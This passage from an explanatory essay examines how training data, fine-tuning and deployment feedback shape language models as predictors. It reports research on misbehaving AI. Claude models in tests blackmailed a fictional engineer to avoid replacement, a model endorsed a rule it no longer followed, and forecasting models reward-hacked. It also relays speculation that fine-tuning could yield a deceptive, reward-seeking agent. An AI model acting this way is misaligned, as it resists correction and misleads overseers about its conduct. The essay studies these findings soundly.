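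| Text about AI in the corpus | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Fine-tuned model, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Added misalignment, throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Added misalignment, at the end only | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Added alignment, throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Added alignment, at the end only | 1% | 1% | 15% |

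Text about well-behaved AI cut the score from 45% to 9%, and the drop was about as large on the textbook questions. Text about misbehaving AI raised the score by only six points when spread throughout training, and did not raise it at all on the textbook questions. The same kind of text had a far stronger effect when added at the end of training, with a tenth of the tokens.

Fine-tuning narrowed the differences but did not remove them. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the unfiltered model scored 34% and the model trained with added alignment text scored 9%. Surprisingly, the model trained with misalignment text throughout did better after fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, at 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Misalignment text at the end of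 training had no such benefit.

### What the scores can show

The textbook questions show that the models had not simply memorised the right answers. But these questions had the same format as the article questions, and the same model wrote both sets from similar literature. Tice and colleagues suspect that the resemblance between their documents and their questions explains much of the effect. They also tried fiction, including versions of public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but it lowered the scores much less. The models hardly differed on a test of the Big Five personality traits.

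Choosing between two letters is also very different from acting. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that a model with 6.9 billion weights cannot carry out the long tasks on which misbehaviour would matter. A single pretraining run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so they could not repeat the conditions with different random starts, and their error bars cover only changes in the prompt. Fine-tuning on other data can also produce similar scores. For example, OLMo-2 7B, a public model of about the same size, scored 8% with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt.

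OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes the closest thing to a replication. OpenAI trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models, on 230,000 of the same synthetic documents. One copy trained on documents about aligned AI, another on documents about misaligned AI, and a third skipped this stage. OpenAI then trained all three to reason in mathematics, code and question answering, but gave them no safety training, which might have hidden the effect.

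On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked in the expected order, although the gaps were smaller. That order did not hold on more realistic tests. In conversations, including some that OpenAI had selected from ChatGPT traffic because they tended to provoke deception, the aligned and misaligned copies scored about the same on all but two tests. On one of those two, the copy trained on text about misaligned AI behaved better. On tasks where the model acts on its own, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

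Both copies trained on documents about AI did at least as well in the conversation tests as the copy that was not. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the whole subject more prominent, however their AI characters behaved. The experiment tested only one amount of text, added at one point in training, so it doesn't rule out stronger effects. But it is evidence against treating the fall from 45% to 9% as a forecast for large reasoning models.

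### Saying one thing and doing another

A model can be wrong about how it behaves on other occasions, although its choice of next word cannot be a wrong prediction of itself. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found an example in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading runs, and trained models with up to 110 billion weights on documents about it. In one version, the dispatchers follow a charter that shares out work fairly and never mentions price. The models then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest.

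When the crew required by the charter was not the cheapest, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. The experimenters then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour the cheapest crew, and the resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so the documents continued to govern what it said about dispatchers even though they no longer governed its choices as a dispatcher.

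Baines and colleagues also looked at two rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. The documents raised the largest model's compliance with these rules from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when the documents described the rules without showing an AI following them, which suggests that part of the effect comes from imitating examples rather than learning a general claim about how AI systems behave. The setting is artificial, and for most conditions they trained only one model. Still, developers who want to know whether text about AI has shaped a model should observe its behavior as well as question it.

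### Transcripts and documents about a model's character

Developers have reported both accidental and deliberate effects of this kind. Anthropic found an accidental one in an early version of Claude Opus 4. The model's pretraining data included about 150,000 published transcripts from an experiment in which an earlier model had faced a fictional conflict with its developers. The transcripts lacked the instructions that set up the fiction. The new model sometimes wrote as though those instructions applied to it, and mentioned an invented chicken company supposedly involved in its training.

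Nothing in the transcripts was about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic thinks the number of transcripts contributed to the effect, as did their format, which resembled the one used in later stages of training. So a document can shape a model's picture of itself by resembling documents in which the model later plays a part. After several small experiments, Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the transcripts had changed the model's behaviour more broadly. Further training removed most of the false memories, and Anthropic began adding marker strings to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can exclude them from future training data.

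Developers can produce this effect deliberately by writing documents about the character a model should have. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from a test in which Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. The researchers believe that safety training had not covered such situations, so the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters do in such stories. In a related test of sabotage, misbehaviour was much more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

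They then trained models on synthetic documents about the principles Anthropic sets out for Claude and on stories about AI systems that follow them. The best mixture lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks that targeted harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that such documents would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

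These results look better than OpenAI's, but the two companies used different documents, models, tests and later training. The success with fiction contrasts with the weak effect in the 6.9-billion-weight models, which may have been too small to apply a lesson from a story to a new situation. Each company tested its own models, so independent replications would be very useful.

After training on the documents, the models answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently, and this difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model does not fully identify with the character called Claude. Text about Claude can therefore make a model good at predicting Claude without making it answer every question as Claude. This is a version of the gap between predictor and character from the second check, except that here the character has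 the model's own name.

### Do base models recognise their own writing?

So far, the prompt or the fine-tuning has told the model that it is playing an AI. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* claims that larger models often work this out for themselves. As a model writes, its text drifts away from anything in the corpus, and the model may notice that a language model is producing it. The claim rests on personal experience. (GPT-4 wrote most of the post from a person's ideas, so the post is itself model-influenced text about language models.)

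Readers of the post disagreed. One doubted that a base model would say it was a language model unless the prompt steered it there, and asked for examples. Another reported seeing the same behaviour in a larger model but was not allowed to share its outputs. A third said that many users of base models had noticed it and that a research group was trying to measure it. The sceptics wanted a reproducible demonstration, and one objected that pretraining would penalise a model for claiming to be a language model unless the corpus contained such claims.

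A model can in principle recognise model-written text, because weak evidence adds up over many tokens. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that a language model wrote the text, and each machine-written token adds 0.01 to the natural logarithm of the odds. After 1,000 tokens, the odds are e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times higher, and the probability is above 99%. But the model must first have learned how machine-written text differs from human text.

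Models can learn to say they are language models from recent corpora, which contain a good deal of machine-written text and many conversations in which a chatbot says what it is. This weakens the sceptic's objection, because such claims no longer need to raise the training loss. It weakens the anecdotes just as much, because a model that says it is a language model may only be continuing a familiar kind of document.

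Training on such text might also teach a model to use its own tendencies to predict what earlier models wrote. Related models tend to favour the same phrases, so this would lower the loss wherever the new model and an earlier one agree. The new model would still be learning about its predecessors, because its own output was not in the corpus. It might then treat its own text as theirs, or detect small differences and not apply what it had learned about them.

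A controlled test would have to separate the ability to notice that a text is odd from the ability to recognise that a language model wrote it, and both from the ability to recognise that this particular model wrote it. Testers could start with the filtered and unfiltered base models released by Tice and colleagues. They could give each model long passages written by people, by another language model and by the model itself, without mentioning AI, and then compare the probability each model assigns to a statement that a machine wrote the passage. If only the unfiltered model reacted to machine-written passages, the difference in training data would explain the effect. To show self-recognition, a model would have to react more strongly to its own passages than to those of a similar model.

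The answer could change the model's forecast for the bank. Suppose a base model is writing a long financial column and would put the risk at 2%, as human columnists usually do. If it starts treating the column as machine-written, it may switch to the figure that AI forecasters give in its corpus. If it also infers that people are about to read the column, the choice between 0.05 and 0.25 from the second check applies.

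### How far this is a self-fulfilling prediction

In Merton's example, the rumour came true because depositors believed it and acted on it. A novel about a treacherous computer can also help bring about what it describes, even if nobody believes it. Training fits the model to how AI characters behave, and when a prompt then gives the model the role of an AI, the model imitates those characters.

A pretrained model did not choose the text it was trained on, and nothing rewards it for writing things that would make later models behave as described. In this it differs from the oracle in the first section, which could have chosen its forecast because that forecast would come true. Text about AI therefore does not overturn the result of the first check, but it does raise a question that independent labels cannot settle, and the model's answer to it comes from the corpus.

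Comparing the filtered and unfiltered models gives a rough estimate of the effect of ordinary web text about AI. Removing most of this text lowered the misalignment score by 14 points in the base model and by 4 points after fine-tuning. Each condition had only one training run, so the 4-point difference could be due to chance. Documents written to resemble the test situations produced much larger shifts.

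Those documents, like the ones about Claude's character, come closer to a deliberate self-fulfilling prophecy. Developers describe a model that does not exist yet, hoping the description will help make itself true. The developers, not the model in training, choose the text for its effect. But they also have language models write it, and in the experiments with Claude, an earlier Claude model revised some of the later training examples to fit the character better.

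## Fifth check: what did fine-tuning reward?

Developers fine-tune almost every language model before the public uses it, and some of their methods do not score predictions of existing text. We can sort these methods by whether the target is fixed before the model answers. If it is, the answer cannot change the target, so the labels are independent, as in pretraining. If developers score the answer after the model gives it, the answer affects its own score, and we have to check how.

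### Training on answers that already exist

In supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token. Training uses the same log loss and teacher forcing as pretraining. For example, a bank clerk's written reply to a depositor stays the same whatever the model predicts.

Hubinger and colleagues therefore see this method as basically a continuation of pretraining. It works like a very long prompt, giving the model more evidence about what kind of document to continue than would fit in its input. They make exceptions for data that depend on the model itself and for data selected by a standard other than how well they represent the world. OpenAI's FeedME, which fine-tunes on outputs that scored highly, falls under both, and they expect it to act much like reinforcement learning. The labels are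 fixed during each run, but the selection between runs favours whatever the scorers liked.

In distillation, a student model learns to predict text written by another model, its teacher. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from such a student, a model with 14 billion weights that learned from 800,000 samples of reasoning by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The teacher's text exists before the student predicts it, so the student's labels are independent of its predictions. But the student also learns whatever the teacher's training rewarded. If that training favoured text that pleases readers, the student learns to write pleasing text, even though it was never scored on that itself. The fifth check therefore has to cover the teacher's training as well.

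Some developers have the student write the text and train it to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The student cannot change those probabilities for a given context, but the tokens it chooses determine which contexts come up. If training also credits each token for how closely the student matches the teacher on later tokens, it rewards the student for steering towards text on which the two models easily agree.

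Preference optimisation uses stored comparisons in which someone read two answers and marked the better one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common version, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the model as it was before fine-tuning. The comparisons are finished before the run begins, so these labels are independent too. However, they record which answer a reader preferred, not the next token of a document. If readers preferred flattery, the model learns to flatter even though it never influenced those readers.

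The preferences used in fine-tuning can come from actual outcomes instead of a reader's judgment. In a related project, Turtel and colleagues had a model write pairs of forecasts, ranked the forecasts in each pair by how close they were to what happened, and then applied DPO.

### Scoring what the model has just written

In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a program scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In RLHF, the score usually comes from a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to predict which text a person would prefer. There is no correct text to compare the answer with. The score depends entirely on how the reward model, standing in for a human reader, rates the answer. While the reward model is frozen, no real depositor has to react for the answer to get its score.

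The stand-in is imperfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that human annotators agreed with each other only 68% of the time in one study and 72% in another. They also warn that a tuned model can find texts that exploit weaknesses in the reward model. (Some developers gather rewards from live users, which belongs to the sixth check.)

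Reinforcement learning on task outcomes covers very different cases. A mathematics problem has a fixed answer, although the model's reasoning affects whether it finds that answer. But an agent rewarded when a customer keeps her savings in the bank can earn that reward only by influencing her. The name of the training algorithm doesn't distinguish these cases, so we have to check where the reward comes from.

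A few methods reward a model's answers without checking them against an external answer. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) mentions rewards based on majority voting, among others. Suppose that in 60% of its attempts a model says a bank will survive, and in the other 40% it says the bank will fail. If a program rewards the majority answer, training pushes the model towards saying "survive" every time. A model that always says "fail" would score just as well, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is true.

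| Method | Is the target fixed first? | Are the labels independent? | How the answer affects its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations | Yes | Yes | Only by matching the text |
| Distillation on stored text | Yes | Yes | Only by matching the teacher's text |
| Preference optimisation on stored comparisons | Yes | Yes, but they record verdicts | Only by fitting the stored verdicts |
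| Reinforcement learning with a frozen reward model | No | There are no labels | Through the predicted reaction of a reader |
| Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers | Yes | Yes | Only by matching the known answer |
| Reinforcement learning on live outcomes | No | No | Through anything it changes in the world |

### How a KL penalty changes the base model

Reinforcement learning on reward alone destroys the variety of a model's output. Korbak and colleagues point out that the best policy then gives all its probability to the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. RLHF usually adds a penalty for departing from the model's original probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and this penalty gives the best policy a simple form.

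Write π₀(x) for the probability that the model gives a complete answer x before reinforcement learning, π(x) for its probability afterwards, and r(x) for the reward. For simplicity, we take the starting model to be the base model. Training maximises

J(π) = Σ_x π(x) · r(x) − β · Σ_x π(x) · ln(π(x) / π₀(x))

The left-hand sum is the expected reward. The right-hand sum is the KL divergence, and β sets the price of departing from the base model. Now define a candidate for the best policy:

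π\*(x) = π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x) = β · ln(π\*(x) / π₀(x)) + β · ln Z

Substituting this for r(x) in J(π), the terms in π₀ cancel and leave

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · Σ_x π(x) · ln(π(x) / π\*(x))

The first term does not depend on π. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. So J is highest when π = π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent, with a whole sequence of states in place of the answer.

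Suppose the base model gives one answer a probability of 0.10 and another 0.90, and the reward is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. With β = 0.5, the reward multiplies the odds of the first answer by e², or about 7.4. Its new probability is 0.10 · 7.39 / (0.10 · 7.39 + 0.90), or 0.45. With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the probability is 0.9996. At β = 0.5, a model that always gave the first answer would have an expected reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.5 · ln 10, or 1.15, so it would do worse than the base model.

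The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and e^(r(x)/β) as the strength of the evidence. Suppose a rater reads samples from the base model, always accepts the rewarded answer, and accepts the other with probability e^(−1/β), which is 13.5% for β = 0.5 and about 1 in 22,000 for β = 0.1. The accepted answers have exactly the probabilities above, so the tuned model outputs what the base model would have written, given that this rater accepted it.

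The same construction works for any reward with an upper limit, although the imagined rater may be strange. Hubinger and colleagues suggest choosing the reward so that the condition has a clear meaning. A developer could ask people for the probability that an answer has some property and use the logarithm of that probability as the reward. With β = 1, the formula then gives the base model's answers conditional on the property.

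### Rewards that depend on a reader's reaction

The formula applies to any reward, including one for changing somebody's behaviour. Take the first version of the invented bank, in which a published forecast of survival is right 97% of the time and a published forecast of failure is right 99% of the time. Suppose the base model forecasts failure with probability 0.10 and survival with probability 0.90. The developers publish its forecasts and give a reward of 1 for each one that comes true. When rewards vary by chance, the formula uses the average reward in place of r(x). Here the average is 0.99 for a forecast of failure and 0.97 for a forecast of survival, a difference of 0.02.

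With β = 0.01, this advantage multiplies the odds of forecasting failure by e^(0.02/0.01), again e². The model now forecasts failure 45% of the time, and with β = 0.002 it does so 99.96% of the time. If the developers hid every forecast until the outcome was known, a forecast of failure would be right only 3% of the time, and the model would almost never forecast failure at either value of β.

In both cases, the tuned model is exactly the base model under a condition. With published forecasts, the condition is that the forecast came true after people read it, and reinforcement learning selects the forecast that does the most to make itself come true. So the KL result can be correct even when training rewards influence, and a developer who cites it still has to show what training rewarded.

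A frozen reward model weakens this link but doesn't remove it. If raters trust confident advice more than cautious advice of the same accuracy, the reward model learns their preference and training makes the advice more confident. The text influences no one during training, but training still selects it for an effect it would have on readers like those raters.

### Is the tuned model still a predictor?

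The formula describes what a perfectly trained model outputs on its training prompts. It does not establish whether the real model computes that output by predicting text. Hubinger and colleagues describe two possibilities. In the first, which they call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, the tuned model is still a predictor and has only learned to apply a particular condition. In the second, fine-tuning has produced something else, such as an agent that seeks high reward and may deceive its developers to get it. They find the first possibility plausible but uncertain.

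The KL result supports the conditioning hypothesis, as does the fact that reinforcement learning starts with a model trained only to predict. Hubinger and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which larger models performed better at the start of RLHF but otherwise improved in much the same way, as we would expect if size mainly improves the prior. Hubinger and colleagues concede that other accounts of RLHF might well predict the same pattern.

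Korbak and colleagues mention another regularity, for which they have no explanation. In earlier RLHF experiments, the expected reward rose roughly in a straight line with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For small changes, the formula implies such a line. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base model, fine-tuning with a given β raises the expected reward above the base model's by about σ²/β, at a divergence of about σ²/(2β²), so the gain is about σ times the square root of twice the divergence. This match mildly supports the formula, but it does not show how the model computes its answers.

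The first evidence on the other side is mode collapse, the tendency of tuned models to settle on one successful kind of answer. According to the formula, two answers with equal rewards should keep their relative odds from the base model. If the base model wrote one polite refusal twice as often as another and raters liked both equally, the tuned model should still write it twice as often. In practice, tuned models often drop acceptable alternatives.

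Hubinger and colleagues explain this by what each kind of training penalises. Pretraining penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to something people write, and much less for occasionally writing something nobody would. RLHF penalises answers that people would reject, but barely penalises the loss of an acceptable kind of answer. Mode collapse therefore shows that real training falls short of the ideal result, but it doesn't show that the model has become an agent.

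Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways fine-tuning could turn a predictor into an agent. First, a base model needs some machinery for pursuing goals in order to predict people, since people pursue goals. Fine-tuning for helpfulness might start with a prediction of a very helpful person and gradually remove everything except that machinery, which would then determine the model's answers directly. Second, the simplicity argument from the second check may favour a deceptive agent instead, because the condition "what a helpful assistant would say" may take more information to specify than a simple goal does. Both arguments are speculative, but the pressure they describe is absent when a user types a condition into a prompt, because the model then doesn't have to store it.

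Even if the conditioning hypothesis is true, the reward may not determine which condition the model learned. "This is a very helpful AI" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" can lead to the same answers throughout training. Hubinger and colleagues propose mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, or penalising divergence from the base model, to make it more likely that the model remains a predictor. Stopping early may have a similar effect to the penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, an explicit penalty raised the reward model's score but not the true quality of the answers.

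### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. The log loss used in pretraining encourages calibration. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) contains the best-known comparison of calibration before and after fine-tuning. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but they matched much less well after fine-tuning.

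This loss of calibration follows from the KL formula, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 had stopped being a predictor. Suppose the base model can't distinguish between a set of questions, so it gives one option 70% and the other 30% on each, and the first option is right in 70% of cases. If the developers then reward correct answers, with β = 0.1, the first option earns an average reward of 0.7 and the second 0.3, so the odds rise from 7:3 to about 127:1. The tuned model chooses the first option 99.2% of the time but is still right in only 70% of the cases where it does. Its probabilities now describe the answer a grader would reward, and a user who reads them as probabilities of being right will overestimate how likely the model is to be right.

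Later studies mostly ask a model to write down a probability and compare it with what happened. They report the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the forecast probability and how often the events happened, when the forecasts are sorted into ten groups of equal size. On 1,265 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, Turtel and colleagues measured an error of 0.093 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.089 for the distilled model they started from. The market's prices had an error of 0.043.

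In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.185 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an openly available model, before training on forecasts and 0.128 afterwards. In the same test, the trained model was better calibrated than four frontier models from Anthropic and Google, including Claude Opus 4.5. These errors can't be compared with o1's, because Afifi and colleagues left out questions on which the market was already nearly certain.

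Neither study repeats the GPT-4 comparison, since the starting models had already been fine-tuned and wrote out their probabilities. But both show that fine-tuning can improve calibration when the reward depends on the stated probability. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the reward directly. Models rewarded only for correct answers stated such poor probabilities that they scored worse than if they had always stated zero. Adding a proper scoring rule to the reward improved calibration, and the improvement carried over to tests of factual knowledge and science unrelated to forecasting.

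### Forecasters trained on resolved questions

Developers train these forecasting models using reinforcement learning with independent labels. They take a question that has already been resolved, such as whether a bank failed by June, and give the model only information from before the outcome. The model writes its reasoning and a probability p, and a program compares p with the outcome y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Turtel and colleagues use the reward −(p − y)², the negative of the Brier score. Every training forecast is equivalent to an erased forecast in the counterfactual oracle, because the event is already over and the model's reasoning and probability can't affect it.

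Chandak and colleagues ask the model for a specific answer, such as the name of the next prime minister of Ukraine, and a probability q that it is right. Their scoring rule is 2Fq − q², where F is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the first section's example of a proper scoring rule, with q in place of o. When they used it alone, the model answered "Unknown" with a probability near zero in about 40% of cases. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an expected score of only 0.01, so training rewarded it barely more than "Unknown". They then added a full point for a correct answer, which raised the expected reward for that guess to 0.11 without changing the best value of q. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

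Their trained model has 8 billion weights and beat the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on the scoring rule. Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 market questions and then added 100,000 synthetic ones. The average forecast of seven runs had a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better) and a calibration error of 0.062. The starting model's Brier score was 0.215, o1's was 0.202 and the market's was 0.151.

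Newer systems also learn to look for evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) trained systems that could consult news summaries or old revisions of Wikipedia. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a model search an archive of dated news and forecast the same event on several dates, scoring each forecast against the eventual outcome. Training on 1,028 events lowered the model's Brier score on new events from 0.731 to 0.626. Training on one date per event lowered it only to 0.668. These scores are higher than Turtel and colleagues' because many questions had several possible outcomes, and the score adds up the squared errors for all of them.

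Ye and colleagues then gave fixed sets of articles to different models to find out where the gain came from. The articles the trained model had found improved every model's score, by only 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat its untrained version by about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities, and a little came from better searching.

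Afifi and colleagues' headline result is weak support for the claim that their trained model forecasts better than the frontier models. On 265 questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.254, narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question, and the market scored 0.189, although the questions were hard and the models did not see the market price. The improvement in calibration is more convincing.

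### How a good score can still produce bad probabilities

Independent labels and a proper scoring rule do not guarantee honest probabilities, because the training algorithm can distort the reward. Most of these studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model answer the same question several times and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The standard version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

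Ye and colleagues prove that this division changes which forecast training favours. Let q(k) be the true probability of outcome k, and σ(k) the standard deviation of the forecasts' scores when k happens. For large groups, training moves the forecast towards probabilities proportional to q(k) / σ(k), ignoring a small constant that keeps the division stable.

Suppose a bank has a true failure risk of 5% and the model's forecasts vary slightly around 0.05. For each unit of change in p, the score changes by about 1.9 if the bank fails, when it is −(p − 1)², and by about 0.1 if the bank survives, when it is −p². The scores therefore vary 19 times as much after a failure, so the division gives each failure one-nineteenth of the weight of each survival. The new target is (0.05 / 1.9) / (0.05 / 1.9 + 0.95 / 0.1), or about 0.3%. As the forecast falls, the target falls further, so training drives the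 forecast towards zero.

Turtel and colleagues saw this kind of overconfidence. With standard GRPO and no further safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. Ye and colleagues found that the division made probabilities worse but barely changed how often the most likely outcome was right. A developer who tracked only accuracy would therefore have missed the problem.

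Models can learn other shortcuts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that early attempts at pure reinforcement learning led to incomplete reasoning and consistent reward hacking, in which the model earns its reward without doing the intended task. The researchers had to fine-tune the model on written examples of reasoning before using reinforcement learning.

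### When the outcome leaks

A model's answer cannot affect the outcome of a question that has already been resolved. However, if the developers let information about the outcome leak to the model, its answer can depend on that information. Fine-tuning then rewards the model for recognising what happened instead of predicting it, even though the labels are still independent of its answers.

Leaks are often in the question itself. Chandak and colleagues used language models to write questions from news articles, and more than 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer. Training on unfiltered questions made the model's forecasts worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the wording. After they removed the leaks, the same kind of training improved the forecasts.

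The choice of questions can reveal an outcome even when the wording does not. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Newspapers write less about the company afterwards, so a program that generates questions from later articles will produce fewer questions about it than a forecaster would have expected at the time. Search results can also reveal outcomes. A search restricted to dates before 6 January 2021 can return an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College that ranks highly only because of what happened that day.

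The model may also have learned the outcome in pretraining. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that instructing a model to ignore everything after a certain date fails, because models cannot reliably separate what they learned about earlier events from what they learned about later ones. Ye and colleagues avoid the problem by training only on events after the public release of their starting model. Turtel and colleagues train on each question once, in chronological order, because a model trained on the questions again after learning the outcomes effectively "learns the future".

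Afifi and colleagues filter the evidence in three stages. They block prediction-market sites, remove material dated after the forecast, and have another language model judge each remaining result. This can also remove useful evidence. In one example, the model had to forecast in June 2026 whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected a Wikipedia page about the 2018 American withdrawal from the nuclear agreement, and the model reasoned largely from material about that withdrawal and the 2024 election. Its forecast of 20% scored well because no such meeting took place, but it was based on little current evidence.

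When the filters work, this training comes closer to erasure than pretraining does. A question that a market resolved last month has the same form as one that is still open, and both concern events after the model's corpus ends, so the model has less chance to learn separate rules for finished and live events. But people in the resolved cases had usually seen other forecasts, such as the market price. Training therefore teaches the model to predict a world in which people read the market's forecast but not the model's. The market serves as the stand-in predictor from the second check.

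## Sixth check: do deployed outputs come back to the model?

A model that passes the first five checks at release can still end up forecasting the effects of its own answers. Once people use it, its output can come back to it by several routes. These routes differ in speed and whether the returning output changes the model's weights.

| Route | What comes back | How soon | Do the weights change? |
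|---|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The model's own words and the user's replies | Seconds | No |
| Search and other tools | Published answers and reports of their effects | Hours to days | No |
| Training on user feedback | Ratings and other reactions | About two hours to several months | Yes |
| The corpus of a later model | Published text of every kind | Months to years | Yes, in the later model |

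The third check covered later corpora. A model's outputs come back to it most directly during generation, when each sentence it writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one.

### When a model reads its own words

All the text in a pretraining context comes from other people, who often had information about the subject that the model lacked. Once the model is in use, it generates a growing part of the context itself. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shaking the foundations* that a model which treats both kinds of text alike will draw false conclusions from its own output.

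The paper opens with an imagined conversation between a customer and a fast-food chatbot. The customer asks what is on the menu, and the chatbot says cheeseburgers. The customer says it's actually tacos, and the chatbot agrees. But when the customer asks again, the chatbot goes back to saying cheeseburgers. A second correction doesn't last either.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the model learned from transcripts in which 60% of restaurants served cheeseburgers and the rest served tacos. The staff had read the menu and named the right dish 99% of the time, while customers were right 90% of the time. The model doesn't know this restaurant's menu, so it guesses cheeseburgers. If it then treats its guess like a waiter's statement, the odds of cheeseburgers rise from 1.5 to 1 to 148.5 to 1. The customer's correction divides the odds by 9, which still leaves 16.5 to 1, or 94%.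 The model may agree with the customer out of politeness, as waiters do, but when the customer asks again it goes back to cheeseburgers. If the polite agreement isn't evidence about the menu, each further round of guess and correction multiplies the odds by 99/9, or 11, so the model becomes more confident in cheeseburgers despite being corrected.

The mistake is to count the guess as evidence. A waiter says "cheeseburgers" because they are on the menu, but nothing on the menu caused the model to say it. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat the model's own words as an intervention, a value that the model has set itself, and write do(a) in place of a. Let θ be the hidden fact (the menu), a the model's statement and o the customer's reply. The two ways of updating are

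P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The two formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that a knowledgeable speaker would make the statement. Without it, the first correction lowers the probability of cheeseburgers to 14% and the second to about 2%. If the menu is in the prompt, the two formulas give the same result, because the model has no hidden fact to infer from its own words.

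Ortega and colleagues also simulate a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model has learned from an expert who knows the best arm, pulls it 60% of the time and pulls each of the others 10% of the time. The model then plays without being told which arm is best. If it treats its own pulls as the expert's, each pull multiplies by 0.6/0.1 = 6 the odds that the pulled arm, rather than any given other arm, is the best. A pull that pays nothing also divides those odds by 3, so they still double each time the model pulls an arm that never pays out.

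In one of the three runs shown, the model pulled a poor arm in 19 of 20 rounds, although only five of those pulls produced a reward. In another, it mostly pulled a different poor arm, and in the third it happened to settle on the best one. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it chose the best arm in at least eight of the last ten rounds of every run.

The same thing can happen to a forecast for the invented bank. Suppose a base model is writing an analyst's column, and in its corpus the sentence "the reserves are worse than they look" appears in analysts' columns on 60% of banks that later fail and 3% of banks that survive. If the model happens to write that sentence, and then predicts the rest of the column as if an analyst had written the sentence, its forecast jumps from 5% to 51%, even though no one has looked at the reserves. If a newspaper prints the figure, the real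 failure rate rises to 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.51, or about 46%.

The model writes the alarming sentence in about 6% of its columns, and in the others its forecast drops to about 2%. The average forecast is still 5%, so a newspaper could recover the right figure by generating and averaging many columns, but not from a single column, however well the model had learned its corpus.

The model correctly predicts how a document would continue if a knowledgeable author had written the words so far. No such author exists, so the prediction is about a different document from the real one. This mistake is unrelated to any reward for influence.

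It is less clear how often this matters. Ortega and colleagues worked out the argument on small problems, and they note that the two formulas nearly agree when the rest of the context provides a lot of information about the hidden fact. A long prompt that includes the bank's accounts leaves little to infer from the model's own phrasing. Chat formats also mark which turns are the model's, so a model can learn to weigh its own turns differently if its training rewards this.

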